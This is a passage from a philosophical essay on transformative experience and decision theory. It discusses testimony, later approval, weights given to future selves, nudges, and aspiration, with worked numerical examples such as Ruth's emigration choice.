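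Dougherty and colleagues answer that people have to deal with patchy evidence all the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is very hard to say how confident anyone should be that the next object will be toothpaste, even though everyone knows what toothpaste is like. Dougherty and colleagues are right that the difficulty isn't special to new experiences, but knowing that it also arises elsewhere doesn't much help a woman who can't put a figure on *p*.

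Paul objects to using other people's lives in this way for the same reason she gave in Sally's case, that the choice would not be the chooser's own. In a passage of her book that Pettigrew quotes, she warns of a future "determined by Big Data or Big Morality". She thinks a person who chooses by the data resembles someone who obeys a moral code or her group's customs without sharing the values behind them.

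Pettigrew thinks this comparison fails. Suppose a survey finds that 70% of parents value parenthood highly, and a woman becomes 70% confident that she would too. She then learns that the parents in the survey have drastically different values from hers in every other part of life. She would stop relying on the figure because she was using it to learn about herself, whereas someone who wanted to follow the majority would have no reason to stop. Dougherty and colleagues add that a "first-personal" choice can mean either one that a person makes by imagining the outcome from the inside or one that aims to satisfy her own desires. They think authenticity plausibly requires her to aim at her own desires, but she can do that while relying on a survey.

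This is a good reply if her values will stay roughly as they are. If parenthood will change them, the survey is evidence about the desires of the parent she would become, and Paul asks why she should care about those now. But Paul's question is about whose values should decide the choice, and the survey could still accurately predict how she will later judge it.

### Similar experiences

A person's own past can also be evidence. Lewis thought no description could teach someone the taste of Vegemite, and Dougherty and colleagues agree that a description could not convey all of it. But if Mary reads that Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, and every food of that kind has revolted her, she can reasonably expect to dislike it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes similar work by Zimmerman and Ullman, who model how people decide about unfamiliar things. Someone who has eaten only red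 and green grapes can be fairly sure that a yellow one won't be wildly different.

Several philosophers have made this argument about parenthood. Harman pointed to the experience of caring for a much younger sibling, and Krishnamurthy argues that a person can learn something about parenthood from similar experiences, such as babysitting or raising a cat. Sharadin starts from facts that people can know without any idea of what parenthood feels like, such as that parents tend to be short of sleep and money. Many people, particularly graduate students, know what those shortages feel like and can form a partial picture of parenthood from them.

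As Paul told Harman, people whose earlier experience was similar enough may already have been through the transformation. Randell points out in *Familiar transformative experiences* that if transformative experiences can be imagined, it is unclear how they are epistemically transformative at all. For someone who wants a forecast, this dispute is mostly about what to call the experience. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children and doesn't mind the unpleasant parts has some evidence about how he would take to fatherhood, whether or not it would count as transformative for him.

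The evidence from similar experiences is probably lopsided, though. Sharadin's examples are burdens, and the burdens of parenthood are easier to experience without having a child than its rewards are. Paul observes that reading picture books to a toddler or singing a child to sleep feels different, and means more to an adult, when the child is their own. If the rewards depend on an attachment that a person has never felt, she will know the burdens much better than the rewards, and a forecast based on familiar experiences may well be too gloomy. She can partly correct it by asking parents, who know both.

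Imagination might fill some of the gap. The philosopher Amy Kind argues that imagining a transformative experience differs only in degree from imagining an ordinary one. Most people can imagine babysitting for the first time, and someone with a good enough imagination could work up gradually from there to imagining having a child. Nomy Arpaly, another philosopher, blames people's failures on their "crappy" imaginations, because they overlook details they could have worked out. Most people, for example, have never considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. On either view, people who have never had an experience are only partly ignorant of it, and they can reduce their ignorance by thinking harder.

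Paul is much more sceptical. She expects that a Vietnam veteran would disagree if you claimed to know what it was like to fight there because you had seen a graphic film about the war. Kind's proposal looks weakest for people who gain or lose a sense, since a man blind from birth has no faint version of sight to scale up.

But Paul advises people who can't imagine someone else's life to give more weight to what that person tells them about it. This brings her close to Dougherty and colleagues. The worse people are at imagining an outcome, the more reason they have to listen to those who have lived with it.

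### How many choices fit the description

Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, doubt that Paul's problem affects many people, because they think it arises only for someone who cares about what an experience is like above everything else. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, calls such a person a "texture fetishist" and imagines him consulting a crystal ball. He learns exactly how happy and wealthy he would be as a father, what would happen to his career, how pleasant his life would be and how happy the child would be. He still can't decide what fatherhood would be worth, because he doesn't know exactly how it would feel. Bykvist thinks such people are rare and that nobody has to become one to be rational.

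Bykvist accepts Paul's account for a narrow set of choices, such as tasting a durian in a safe place where nothing else is at stake. Going to war or having a child affects other people and much of the chooser's life. Someone who said she became a mother to find out how it felt would usually sound frivolous. Bykvist also doubts Paul's solution of choosing for the sake of discovery. If a person can't know how parenthood will feel, she can't know how discovering it will feel either, so the value of the discovery is just as hard to estimate.

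Paul replies that moral and other objective values matter but often don't settle a personal choice. A woman deciding between an unfettered career and a child may have no duty to choose either. She has to give up one life for the other, and Paul thinks it is natural for her to want to know what each would be like. This seems right, but Bykvist also seems right that very few people care only about what their lives will be like from the inside. Most people probably care about this to some extent, but would still find the crystal ball extremely useful.

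The ball would also settle the prediction question almost completely, because someone who knew in such detail how his life would go could probably tell whether he would be glad of it. But the ball would show him things he hadn't thought to ask about, while real witnesses mostly answer the questions people think to ask them.

### Outcomes that nobody can list

Standard decision theory assumes that a person knows the possible states of the world, the actions she could take and what each would lead to. She is uncertain only about which state is actual. Bykvist contrasts this with "awareness of unawareness", where a person knows that there are possibilities she cannot grasp and that they could make a large difference to her choice. For example, she might expect new technologies to help or harm her plans but lack the concepts to describe them. He suggests that Paul's book belongs to the study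 of such decisions. Paul agrees and mentions another one, the creation of an artificial intelligence that could surpass anything a human could do.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) deals with awareness growth, the discovery of possibilities one hadn't considered. It starts from the puzzle that these discoveries surprise people, yet people also seem to learn in which situations to expect surprises. Someone about to start work in a foreign country can't list the things that will surprise her there, but she can be fairly sure there will be some.

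Pettigrew's method requires a list of possible values and a probability for each. He notes that the possible values are simply numbers, so a person can list them without knowing what might happen to her. However strange parenthood turned out to be, it would be worth some number to the woman in the example. But she got her probabilities from other parents. If there were no other parents, her list would still be complete, but she would have almost nothing to base the probabilities on. Even her assumption that parenthood would be worth either 9 or 1 would be a guess.

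She could instead add one entry to her list for everything she has not thought of. Suppose she gives this entry a probability of 10%, still expects parenthood to be worth 5.8 otherwise, and assumes that staying childless holds no surprises. If the surprises are worth *v* on average, having a child has an expected utility of 0.9 × 5.8 + 0.1*v*, or 5.22 + 0.1*v*. This is more than the 5 she expects from staying childless as long as *v* is above −2.2, so she should have the child unless she thinks the surprises would be quite bad. If she gives the entry a probability of 50%, the total is 2.9 + 0.5*v*, and *v* has to be above 4.2. To choose parenthood, she would then need a reason to think that outcomes she can't describe would be, on average, nearly as good as staying childless.

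The ordinary method therefore still works when the unlisted outcomes are improbable or the chooser can put a bound on how bad they might be, and it becomes less useful as those outcomes become more probable. Parenthood is a fairly easy case by this standard. Billions of people have had children, and what surprises one parent has usually been reported by others. The experience may be new to the woman, but she can ask people who have already had it.

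Testimony is least useful to the people who go first. The first student the vampire bit could not ask another student who had been bitten. The council of nine ministers from the earlier example has the same problem, because no one has lived through the whole of its AI system's plan to hand nearly all paid work to machines and move most people into small towns. The system could still look for people who have lived through parts of the plan. Retired people know what life without a job is like, and members of communes have eaten in shared kitchens. Their reports would be better than nothing and might reveal problems the system had missed.

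But most retired people stopped working after a career, in a country where other people still had jobs, and members of communes usually chose to join. To use their reports to forecast for the whole country, the system would have to assume that the parts of the plan have much the same effects when combined as they do separately, and that they affect people who did not choose them in much the same way. It could build one of the towns first and ask the residents what they thought after a few years. The residents could tell it a great deal about living in such a town while the rest of the country carried on as before, but not about living there once the old cities had emptied and there were no ordinary jobs to go back to.

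## The case that later approval does not settle the choice

Perfect foresight would not have settled the choice for the man who feared that fatherhood would make him boring, and it may not settle a choice of where to live. Suppose Ruth is offered a job in a distant country, and she knows what her life would be like there and at home, and how each would change her. By her present values, she rates going at 3 and staying at 6. If she stays, her values will remain the same. If she goes, she will slowly adopt the values of the people around her, and will then rate going at 9 and staying at 2.

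| | Value of Go | Value of Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth now | 3 | 6 |
| Ruth later, if she stays | 3 | 6 |
| Ruth later, if she goes | 9 | 2 |

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) defines being glad of a choice as valuing its outcome more than the outcome the alternative would have had. If Ruth goes, she will value going at 9 and staying at 2, so she will be glad she went. If she stays, she will value staying at 6 and going at 3, so she will be glad she stayed. Even an accurate forecast of approval can't help her choose, because she will approve of either choice once she has made it.

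With other choices, a person will disapprove of whichever option he takes. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who knows that he will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he doesn't.

Ruth might compare how glad she would be after each choice. She would be glad of going by a margin of 7 and of staying by a margin of only 3. Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) gives a counterexample to this approach. A mother of four is only just managing, and she knows that a fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the child anyway, she will love it and find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad to have been sensible. She would be much gladder if she had the child, because love arouses stronger feelings than prudence does, but Harman thinks she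 should not have it.

### When being glad is a good reason

People often decide what to do by asking what they will later be glad they did, and this usually seems to work. In Harman's example, she could spend the evening working on a paper or seeing a film. She realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could reason in the same way. She can correctly predict that she will love the child and not wish she had waited, yet she should wait.

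Harman thinks the young mother's later preference is perfectly reasonable, even if she admits that her life would have gone much better had she waited and had a different child. She loves the child she has, which gives her a good reason to prefer that this child exists. At fourteen she does not love the child yet, so she does not have that reason.

Harman uses the case to reject a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference in the future, when she will be no worse informed and no worse at judging, she should have that preference now. A similar principle about beliefs is more plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, so a person can treat her better-informed future self as an expert. But which preferences are reasonable can depend on whom she loves and what sort of person she has become, and both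 change.

Being glad of a choice is therefore evidence that it was right. Working on her paper makes Harman's life go better, which is both why she should do it and why she will be glad she did. But her gladness would not show that she had chosen rightly if it were unreasonable or based on misleading evidence, or if she were glad only because she had become attached to someone or could no longer identify with the person she would otherwise have been. Harman applies this to someone who is rather lazy, dislikes authority and doesn't mind either trait. If he joined the army reserves, he would become tough and respectful and be glad of it. Harman does not think this is a good reason for him to join, though many people would.

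Ruth is in much the same position as the recruit. If she goes, she will be glad mainly because going gave her the values she judges it by, so her gladness is poor evidence that she should go. If she stays and is glad, that is no better as evidence, because it would only repeat the preference she has now.

Pettigrew is harsher than Harman and thinks reasoning from "I'll be glad I did it" is always a mistake, even about how to spend an evening, because it ignores what the person wants now and compares the life she chose with one she did not lead. The two disagree less than this suggests, since Harman asks only whether expecting to be glad is evidence that she should make the choice, while Pettigrew asks whether that conclusion follows. When a choice will not change her values, as with most evenings, expecting to be glad is fairly good evidence.

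A forecast is more useful if it predicts that the person would approve of only one of the options. Suppose Ruth would be glad if she went and would regret it if she stayed. Harman leaves open whether even this would show that Ruth should go. It would not show this if some experiences can reasonably make a person regret doing what was in fact best. Harman considers torture as a possible example, but finds no convincing case in which being tortured is best for someone who could still reasonably regret choosing it.

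### The young Russian

In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia rejects his own later judgment in advance. He will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He expects to lose his ideals as he ages, so he signs a document that will hand over the land and that only his wife can cancel. He makes her promise not to cancel it, even if he later asks her to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on transformative experience, he tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later, he asks her to cancel the document.

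Parfit thinks the wife should refuse. This is puzzling, because the person who received a promise can normally release the person who made it. Pettigrew takes Parfit to mean that the older man is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the one who received the promise, and so cannot release his wife from it, just as a son cannot release his father from a promise made to his mother.

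The young man has correctly forecast his later judgment, and that forecast is his only reason for signing the document. So the case shows that a person can know what he will later think and reasonably refuse to be guided by it.

The case less clearly supports present values in general. Suppose the young count had loved his estates, feared that he would turn socialist, and made his wife promise never to let him give them away. Few people would want her to keep that promise. The original story seems persuasive largely because the young man is right that the peasants need the land, whatever he later comes to think. Ruth's preference for her home town has no similar reason behind it.

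If the younger man really does become someone else, it is also hard to see what right he has to bind the older man. The Encyclopedia's entry raises this problem about people with dementia, whose earlier instructions about their care may conflict with what they now want.

### Present values or later ones

The simplest rule is to choose by present values alone, and by this rule Ruth should stay. It protects her from changes that she would welcome only because they had changed her. But it can lead to bad choices when a person's future tastes are the ones that matter. Pettigrew imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 now. Erik loves frightening rides, so by this rule he should pay, even though he probably won't love them at ninety.

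A defender of the rule can reply that Erik wants the same thing now and later, to enjoy himself, and that he will simply stop enjoying rides. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, calls this the unchanging preferences solution. It works well for rides, because only Erik's body has changed. Pettigrew doubts that it works for adopting a child. Erik would need to have wanted something throughout that counted against being a parent before he adopted and in favour of it afterwards, and Pettigrew can't see what that would be.

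Ruth could also ask which values she would prefer to have. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but wishes he cared a little less about seriousness and a little more about fun. His present values therefore give him a reason to spend time with a friend who will change him. If Ruth wished she were more adventurous, she would have a similar reason to go. But people's preferences about their own values often change along with the values, so Ruth may be content to love home now and equally content not to after ten years abroad.

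Bykvist's rule relies on the later values, counting only how a person would feel about a life while leading it. Ruth would compare the 9 she would give to going if she went with the 6 she would give to staying if she stayed, and she would go. Under the same rule, if the man would rate marriage at 5 while married and single life at 4 while single, he should marry, even though he will then wish he were single.

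The rule does badly when changing one's values is easier than changing the world. Pettigrew considers someone who lives in an oppressive society and can either campaign against it or learn to love it. Suppose this person rates life under the oppression at 2 and would rate the slightly freer life they could win by campaigning at 4. If they learned to love the oppression, they would rate life under it at 9. Judged by the later values alone, this person should learn to love the oppression. Pettigrew finds this intolerable, and most people would agree. Bykvist could answer that his rule covers only prudence, and that a prudent choice may be morally wrong. But some similar cases involve no wrong to anyone else. A composer who could be made perfectly happy by losing all interest in music would probably not consider that prudent.

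The philosopher R. A. Briggs proposed a different priority in 2015. According to the Encyclopedia, Briggs favours the preferences a person actually has at some time over those she would have had if she had chosen differently, without favouring present preferences over future ones. This works best when she will have the future preferences whatever she chooses. At ninety, Erik will have a ninety-year-old's tastes whether or not he pays the £50, so those tastes count in full.

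Ruth's future preferences depend on what she does, which makes the rule hard to apply. A simple version gives equal weight to her present self and the later self she actually becomes. If she goes, their ratings of going add up to 3 + 9 = 12 and their ratings of staying to 6 + 2 = 8, so going was right. If she stays, the totals are 6 for going and 12 for staying, so staying was right. This version endorses whichever option she takes, so it helps her choose no more than the forecast of approval did.

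### Giving every self a share

Pettigrew's rule combines present and later values. He thinks of a person as something like a company made up of her selves at different times, with her present self as its chief executive. To value an option, she takes the selves she would have if she chose it, asks how much each values the life that results, and averages their answers, giving some selves more weight than others. If Ruth gives her present self a weight of *w* and her later self the remaining 1 − *w*, the two options score:

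- Go: 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*
- Stay: 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6

She should go if *w* is below one half and stay if it is above. Setting *w* to 1 counts only her present values, and setting it to 0 gives the comparison Bykvist recommends.

If Ruth went, she would rate staying at only 2. Neither sum includes that rating, because if she stays, she never becomes the person who would give it. Pettigrew's rule can therefore favour an option that the person will regret. He defends this with an example about two pills. One makes a diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The other makes her hate both, but hate the ice cream slightly less than the sorbet. She can have the first pill followed by sorbet, or the second followed by ice cream. If she chooses the first option, she will wish she had ice cream instead, and if she chooses the second, she will be glad she doesn't have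 sorbet. She should obviously choose the first, because she will be eating something she loves.

Choosing *w* is the difficult part, because Ruth will have many later selves, and if they all count, they can easily outvote the present one. Suppose she would live abroad for forty years after her values changed, and she counts each year as one self. Going then wins if each of those selves gets more than a fortieth of her present self's weight.

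Pettigrew suggests that the weight a person gives to another of their selves should depend on how closely the two selves are connected. Shared memories and beliefs connect them, and so do the sacrifices a past self made for a later one. He also thinks a self should usually count for less the further its values are from the person's present ones. On this view, the man in the oppressive society can give little weight to a future self that loves oppression.

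Giving less weight to more extreme future values can keep them from dominating the choice, because the lower weight can offset their greater strength. If going would make Ruth rate her new life at 90 instead of 9, her present self would need about 97% of the weight to keep her at home. Pettigrew describes Fernando, who can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. Fernando wants to sign, but he knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should not refuse to sign merely because his older self will feel very strongly about this.

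But the discount applies to good changes as well as bad ones. In his earlier paper on decision theory, Pettigrew worried that it could make people chauvinistic about the values they happen to have. He thought something would have gone wrong if he decided not to adopt a child only because a father's values would be far from his own. A father's values may be as far from a childless man's as a collaborator's are from a rebel's, so Ruth or anyone else who wants to discount only the collaborator's values would need to judge the values themselves. Pettigrew allows giving no weight to impermissible values, but he admits that this deals only with extreme cases. It does not cover someone who sells out by replacing one respectable set of values with another that is easier to satisfy.

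### Whether the numbers can be compared

In a 2022 review of Pettigrew's book, summarised in the Encyclopedia's entry, Paul objected that the rule treats a person's future selves as if they were other people, and that it requires meaningful comparisons between the values of different selves. According to the entry, research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult.

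The first objection matters because Ruth has to care about the later self in the right way. If the emigrant were another person, who would never exist if Ruth stayed, Ruth would not obviously owe her anything and would not benefit from her happiness. Pettigrew's book offers a partial answer. He accepts that a person remains the same person throughout her life, and he uses the company only as a model of how she should decide. The weights also reflect ties that she has with her own selves but not with strangers, which explains why a later self could matter to her. But she still has to consult that self much as a chairman consults a shareholder, and Paul thinks a person's relation to her own future should be closer than that.

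The second objection is that the answer can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Decision theorists usually measure how much a person values something by the risks she would take to get it. They assign numbers to her best and worst outcomes, then rate any other outcome by finding the gamble between those two that she thinks is equally good. The two starting numbers are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Ruth's later ratings of 9 and 2 could therefore be halved and raised by 0.5, to give 5 and 1.5, without changing the emigrant's preferences or her attitude to any gamble. But going would now score 3*w* + 5(1 − *w*), or 5 − 2*w*, which is less than 6 whatever *w* is. So Ruth should emigrate at some values of *w* on the first scale, but at none on the second.

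The rule needs a way to measure both selves' values on one scale. Pettigrew considers giving everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. He rejects this because if a man imagined ever worse tortures, his old worst outcome would rise above 0, and he would then count as valuing a lemon ice cream more. Another method is to find things that a person values equally before and after the change. Ruth may like chocolate ice cream as much abroad as she did at home. But a full description of any outcome includes where she lives, and her view of that has changed, so no complete outcome keeps the same value.

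Pettigrew's own proposal, "matching intervals", relies on comparing differences. Suppose that before leaving, Ruth thought life with her closest friends nearby was 6 points better than life without them. Once abroad, she can tell that her liking for life there has grown by the same amount, so its value has risen from 3 to 9. If she can also tell that her liking for home has fallen by as much as some earlier difference of 4 points, the value of staying has dropped from 6 to 2. These two matches fix the whole scale without her having to say how strong any desire is in itself.

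Comparing how much someone cares about things before and after a change seems possible when the change is modest, since people do say things like "I mind the noise as much as I used to mind the commute". But Ruth would make the comparison after she had changed, using her memory of how much she used to care, and she has to decide before she goes. She would have to rely on other emigrants, who may also remember badly. She may not need much precision, though. If she gives her present self a third of the weight, going scores 7, and it remains the better choice as long as she later rates it above 7.5.

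If different selves' ratings can't be compared at all, that is a problem for Bykvist's comparison of 9 with 6 as well as for Pettigrew's rule, because both put two selves on one scale. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes the general problem as finding a stable standard of well-being when the preferences that set it are unstable. Only the rule of present values avoids this problem, because it uses a single self's ratings.

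### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Governments and employers face the authority question when they influence other people's choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) defends policies that steer people towards one option while leaving them free to take another, such as enrolling workers in a pension scheme unless they opt out. To keep officials from imposing their own values, Thaler and Sunstein require that a nudge make people better off "as judged by themselves".

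The test of whether people are better off "as judged by themselves" is ambiguous about when they judge. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein 2017) distinguishes three kinds of case. In the first, people already have clear preferences, and a nudge helps them get what they want. In the second, a nudge helps people overcome trouble with self-control. In the third, people would be content with whatever they were nudged into, or the nudge itself produces the preference by which they later judge it.

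Suppose Ruth's employer posts staff abroad unless they object, and she never gets round to objecting. She goes, her values change, and she approves of having gone. If the employer had kept staff at home unless they asked to leave, she would have stayed and approved of that. Both policies are therefore acceptable by her later judgment, but only the second is acceptable by her present judgment.

The economist Robert Sugden disputes Sunstein's view that nudges change preferences in this way. In *Nudging and the problem of context-dependent preferences*, Collins quotes his reply to Sunstein about Thomas, a patient who will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor nudges him. In Sugden's version, the doctor only draws Thomas's attention to the benefits of the operation and advises him to have it. This may be right about Thomas, but it is less convincing about Ruth.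 Her employer's policy does not change her values directly either, but it sends her to live for years among people whose values she will come to share.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the test gives no unique answer for transformative choices, since people may be happy either way. They suggest that comparing welfare directly might settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, objects that a person may approve of a nudge only because it changed her values. He proposes instead to judge nudges by his weighted average of her different selves' values.

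Pettigrew's test would give the employer a definite answer about Ruth only if the employer knew how much weight she gives to her present self. Suppose a colleague has the same ratings as Ruth, now and later, but a different weight. If Ruth's *w* is 0.3 and the colleague's is 0.7, going scores 7.2 for Ruth and 4.8 for the colleague, and the posting is a good nudge for Ruth but a bad one for the colleague. The employer could not detect this difference by surveying them abroad a few years later, because both would rate going at 9.

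## The case that new values are chosen or grown into

Several philosophers think that people choose new values or work their way into them, and that a forecast is no substitute for doing so. Ruth's employer could forecast that she would rate going at 9 once she had lived abroad for a few years. On these philosophers' view, it would be a mistake to think of that 9 as something that will just happen to her.

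If they are right, there might be nothing to forecast. Perhaps nothing true today settles what Ruth will come to value, just as many physicists think nothing settles when a radioactive atom will decay. In that case, even someone who knew everything about Ruth and the world today, and could work out whatever follows from it, couldn't predict her values. But a fact can also exist without anyone being able to discover it, like the number of birds over Rome when Caesar died. And some facts that other people can easily predict are still for the person herself to settle. For example, a mother may know exactly how her grown-up son will vote, but he should still fill in the ballot himself.

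### Decisions that change the person who decides

Ullmann-Margalit comes closest to saying that nobody could predict the new values. The decisions she calls "big" are irreversible. An emigrant can usually buy a ticket home, but if living abroad has changed her core beliefs and desires, she returns a different person. Ullmann-Margalit thinks it may then not even make sense to talk of reversing the decision.

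Decision theorists can deal with ordinary changes of mind. For example, they can calculate a traveler's new expectations about her journey from her old ones and the news that a bridge is closed. Ullmann-Margalit argues that a big decision changes too many beliefs and desires at once for this to work. It also changes what the person notices and how she interprets it, much as a drawing of a vase can suddenly look like two faces, so she can't deduce her new outlook from her old one.

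At most, Ullmann-Margalit has described a fact that choosers can't work out from their present values. A predictor can also look at how earlier emigrants changed. In her own story, the man who feared becoming a boring father foresaw his new tastes quite accurately.

Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, discusses a further argument from the 2006 version of Ullmann-Margalit's essay. The argument is that people justify their choices by their basic standards, so they have no reasons left to justify the standards themselves and must choose them "in total freedom". Ben-Menahem replies that this treats a person's values like the axioms of a geometry. In practice, people revise even deep norms when those norms lead to results they can't accept, much as scientists revise a theory that keeps failing its tests.

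Ben-Menahem's reply seems right, but the prediction question doesn't depend on it, because a choice made without reasons can still have causes. Ullmann-Margalit herself says that causes and motives, more than reasons, drive religious converts, and a predictor could use those. A footnote to *Big Decisions* also quotes a comic poem by Piet Hein, which advises anyone who can't make up their mind to spin a penny, because they will suddenly know what they are hoping for while it is in the air, not because the coin should decide. If the trick works, the person already had the preference before the coin went up but couldn't see it.

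Ullmann-Margalit thinks nobody can optimise a big decision by finding the option that best satisfies their desires given their beliefs, because those desires and beliefs will change. But people can sometimes make a big decision reasonably by breaking it into small, reversible steps. A woman who is unsure about marrying a man can live with him first. An academic offered a post in a country she has never visited can teach there for a term, then bring her family for a year before deciding.

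Each step gives the academic some evidence about how she responds to the new life, but it also changes her. After a year abroad, she may accept the post by standards she didn't have when she arrived. Ullmann-Margalit describes a similar process, "drifting", in which a person makes a series of small decisions and sees only afterwards that together they determined her life. She cites a study reporting that many law-breakers come to their careers this way. Unlike a drifter, the academic knows how much is at stake, but her values can still shift between steps.

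### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes that people stop trying to estimate what a transformative outcome would be worth and instead ask whether they want to discover it. For Paul, a prospective parent who chooses rationally does so "in order to discover who you'll become".

*Choosing to be changed*, an essay on this proposal, applies it to Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is thinking of volunteering at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't tell what working there would be like or how it would change her, but she can tell whether she wants to find out. If she does, she can rationally go, whether the experience turns out well or badly, and if she would rather not, she can rationally stay at home.

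Villiger reports that the proposal has won little support, for three main reasons. One is that Paul's own argument that unknown subjective values swamp everything else also counts against the proposal. If finding out is worth 3 to Julia, but the life itself could be worth anything from −20 to 20, it is unclear why the 3 should decide the matter.

Critics also ask what kind of value there is in discovery. Bykvist pointed out that if the value lies in how the discovery feels, Julia can't know it beforehand. If it lies in knowing more about life, it is not a subjective value, and Paul has said that non-subjective values can't settle these choices alone. Bykvist prefers the second reading, because people who are curious about durian want to know how it tastes and don't care how the knowing feels. On that reading, curiosity is an ordinary consideration that Julia can weigh against her safety and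 her duties without reframing the choice.

The remaining objection is that Paul's proposal, to choose an experience for what one would discover, doesn't help when every option is transformative. If Julia is choosing between going to Syria and having her first child, she would discover something either way. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Agnes Callard (2017) calls Paul's reason "paradoxically promiscuous" because it supports both having a child and emigrating.

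Julia also seems to have a much better reason to go than finding out who she would become. *Choosing to be changed* points out that she values being a doctor and wants to help people in need, which is a reason to go whatever the experience would be like. She could also give this reason to her patients, who might be unhappy to hear that she came for the sake of discovery. Paul allows that people can choose for reasons of this kind, so the example is best read as limiting how much discovery should count.

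The view that people discover their new values assumes that there will be something to discover, and Paul's account mostly suggests that a perfect predictor could know it before they do. Paul grants that a woman's perfect duplicate could tell her what parenthood would be worth to her, which makes sense only if the woman's response depends on what she is like and what happens to her. But her response also depends on the child, and before conception there may be no fact about which child she will have, so even a perfect predictor might know only the probabilities.

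Paul's advice also has the odd consequence that a favorable forecast would weaken Julia's reason to go to Syria. If the predictor told her that she would come home calmer, less ambitious and glad she went, she would still not know what Syria was like, but she would already know a good deal about who she would become.

### Growing into a value

Callard thinks people often work for years to acquire a value, a process she calls aspiration. Bill, one of her examples, has never liked classical music. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to one piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He isn't trying to relax or seem sophisticated, and the project takes time and money from things he already cares about. He could say he is doing it because music is valuable in itself, but that would sound hollow because he can't yet hear what is valuable about it. The Stanford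 Encyclopedia's entry gives a similar example, a would-be wine connoisseur who at first has no idea what to look for in a sip.

In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that such people act on a kind of reason she calls proleptic. Part of the reason makes sense to Bill now, because he suspects that he is missing something good. He will understand the rest only if he becomes someone who loves music. He knows that he understands the reason poorly, and part of what he wants is to understand it better.

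Callard contrasts aspiration with self-cultivation, in which a person changes herself to serve a value she already has. Callard gave up vegetarianism while visiting relatives in Hungary because refusing their food conflicted with her idea of a good guest, and she could say in advance exactly what she would gain. When she started a doctorate in classics, she could say only that she hoped for a fulfilling life. She learned what was valuable about the subject by translating thousands of pages.

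*The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018) sets out a puzzle about whether aspiration is possible, which Callard adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Bill's love of music follows from values he already has, he has not acquired a new value, but if it doesn't, it seems to be something that happened to him rather than his own work. Callard answers that the later self sets the standard that the earlier self tries to meet. When a slow movement bores Bill, he takes his boredom as a sign that he has more to learn, not that the music is bad.

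This also makes parenthood look less abrupt than it does in Paul's account. Callard thinks people usually start becoming parents long before they have a child. Thomason's (2019) *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* explains that they imagine parenthood, read about it and watch other people's children with their own future in mind. A couple says "let's go for it" in the middle of this process, and the learning continues after the birth. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration* points out that Paul and Ullmann-Margalit both assume a single decision, after which the change takes its own course.

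Callard's account of aspiration is probably right about couples who plan for years to have children. But other people become parents by accident and love their children just as much, so aspiration can't be the only way to come to value parenthood. Even careful planners may find that their attachment to a particular baby owes little to their preparation.

Thomason doubts that people can always tell whether they are aspiring. Someone who is trying to like yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so, especially if her friends expect healthy people to like yoga. Looking back may not help. A woman who exercises early because she has no other time may slowly become a morning person and come to see what is good about it, without ever having tried to. Her later approval would sound much like Bill's. So if Bill says in three years that music was worth the trouble, that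 is some evidence that he found what he was looking for, but his diary from the first year would be better evidence.

Callard's view is compatible with predicting Bill's later values. She holds that his efforts succeed or fail by the standard of a self that doesn't exist yet, but she distinguishes that standard from the causes that bring that self about. She allows that Bill's present desires and ideas can explain those causes in the ordinary way. A perfect predictor could therefore say that Bill will love Schubert in three years.

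But even with the forecast, Bill would still have to do the listening himself. Callard makes this point about her university students, who at first can't see what is valuable about the subjects they study. She thinks a teacher can properly decide what a small child should learn to care about. An adult student needs the teacher's help, but has to work out what to value herself, even if she does it badly. That would still be true if the teacher could predict the result.

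### Commitment as a source of reasons

Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, argues that the act of choosing can itself change a person, before the choice has any further effects. Mike May, who regained partial sight after 43 years of blindness, was changed by what followed his choice to have an operation. But a Hollywood plastic surgeon who chooses to give up her wealth and volunteer in a war zone may change who she is by making that choice, even before she leaves.

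Chang's account depends on the idea that choices are hard when the options are "on a par". *Hard Choices* uses this term for options that a person can compare, though neither is better and they are not equal. One of Ullmann-Margalit's examples is a young person talented enough to become either a concert pianist or a mathematician. Neither career may be better for her. They are not equally good either, because then a slightly higher salary for mathematicians would settle the matter, and it doesn't. If each career had an exact value for her, one value would be higher or the two would be the same. So when options are on a par, the rule of expected utility lacks the exact values it needs.

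Chang thinks the young woman can then create a reason to prefer one career by committing to it. If she commits to the piano, she makes herself into someone for whom the piano is the right choice.

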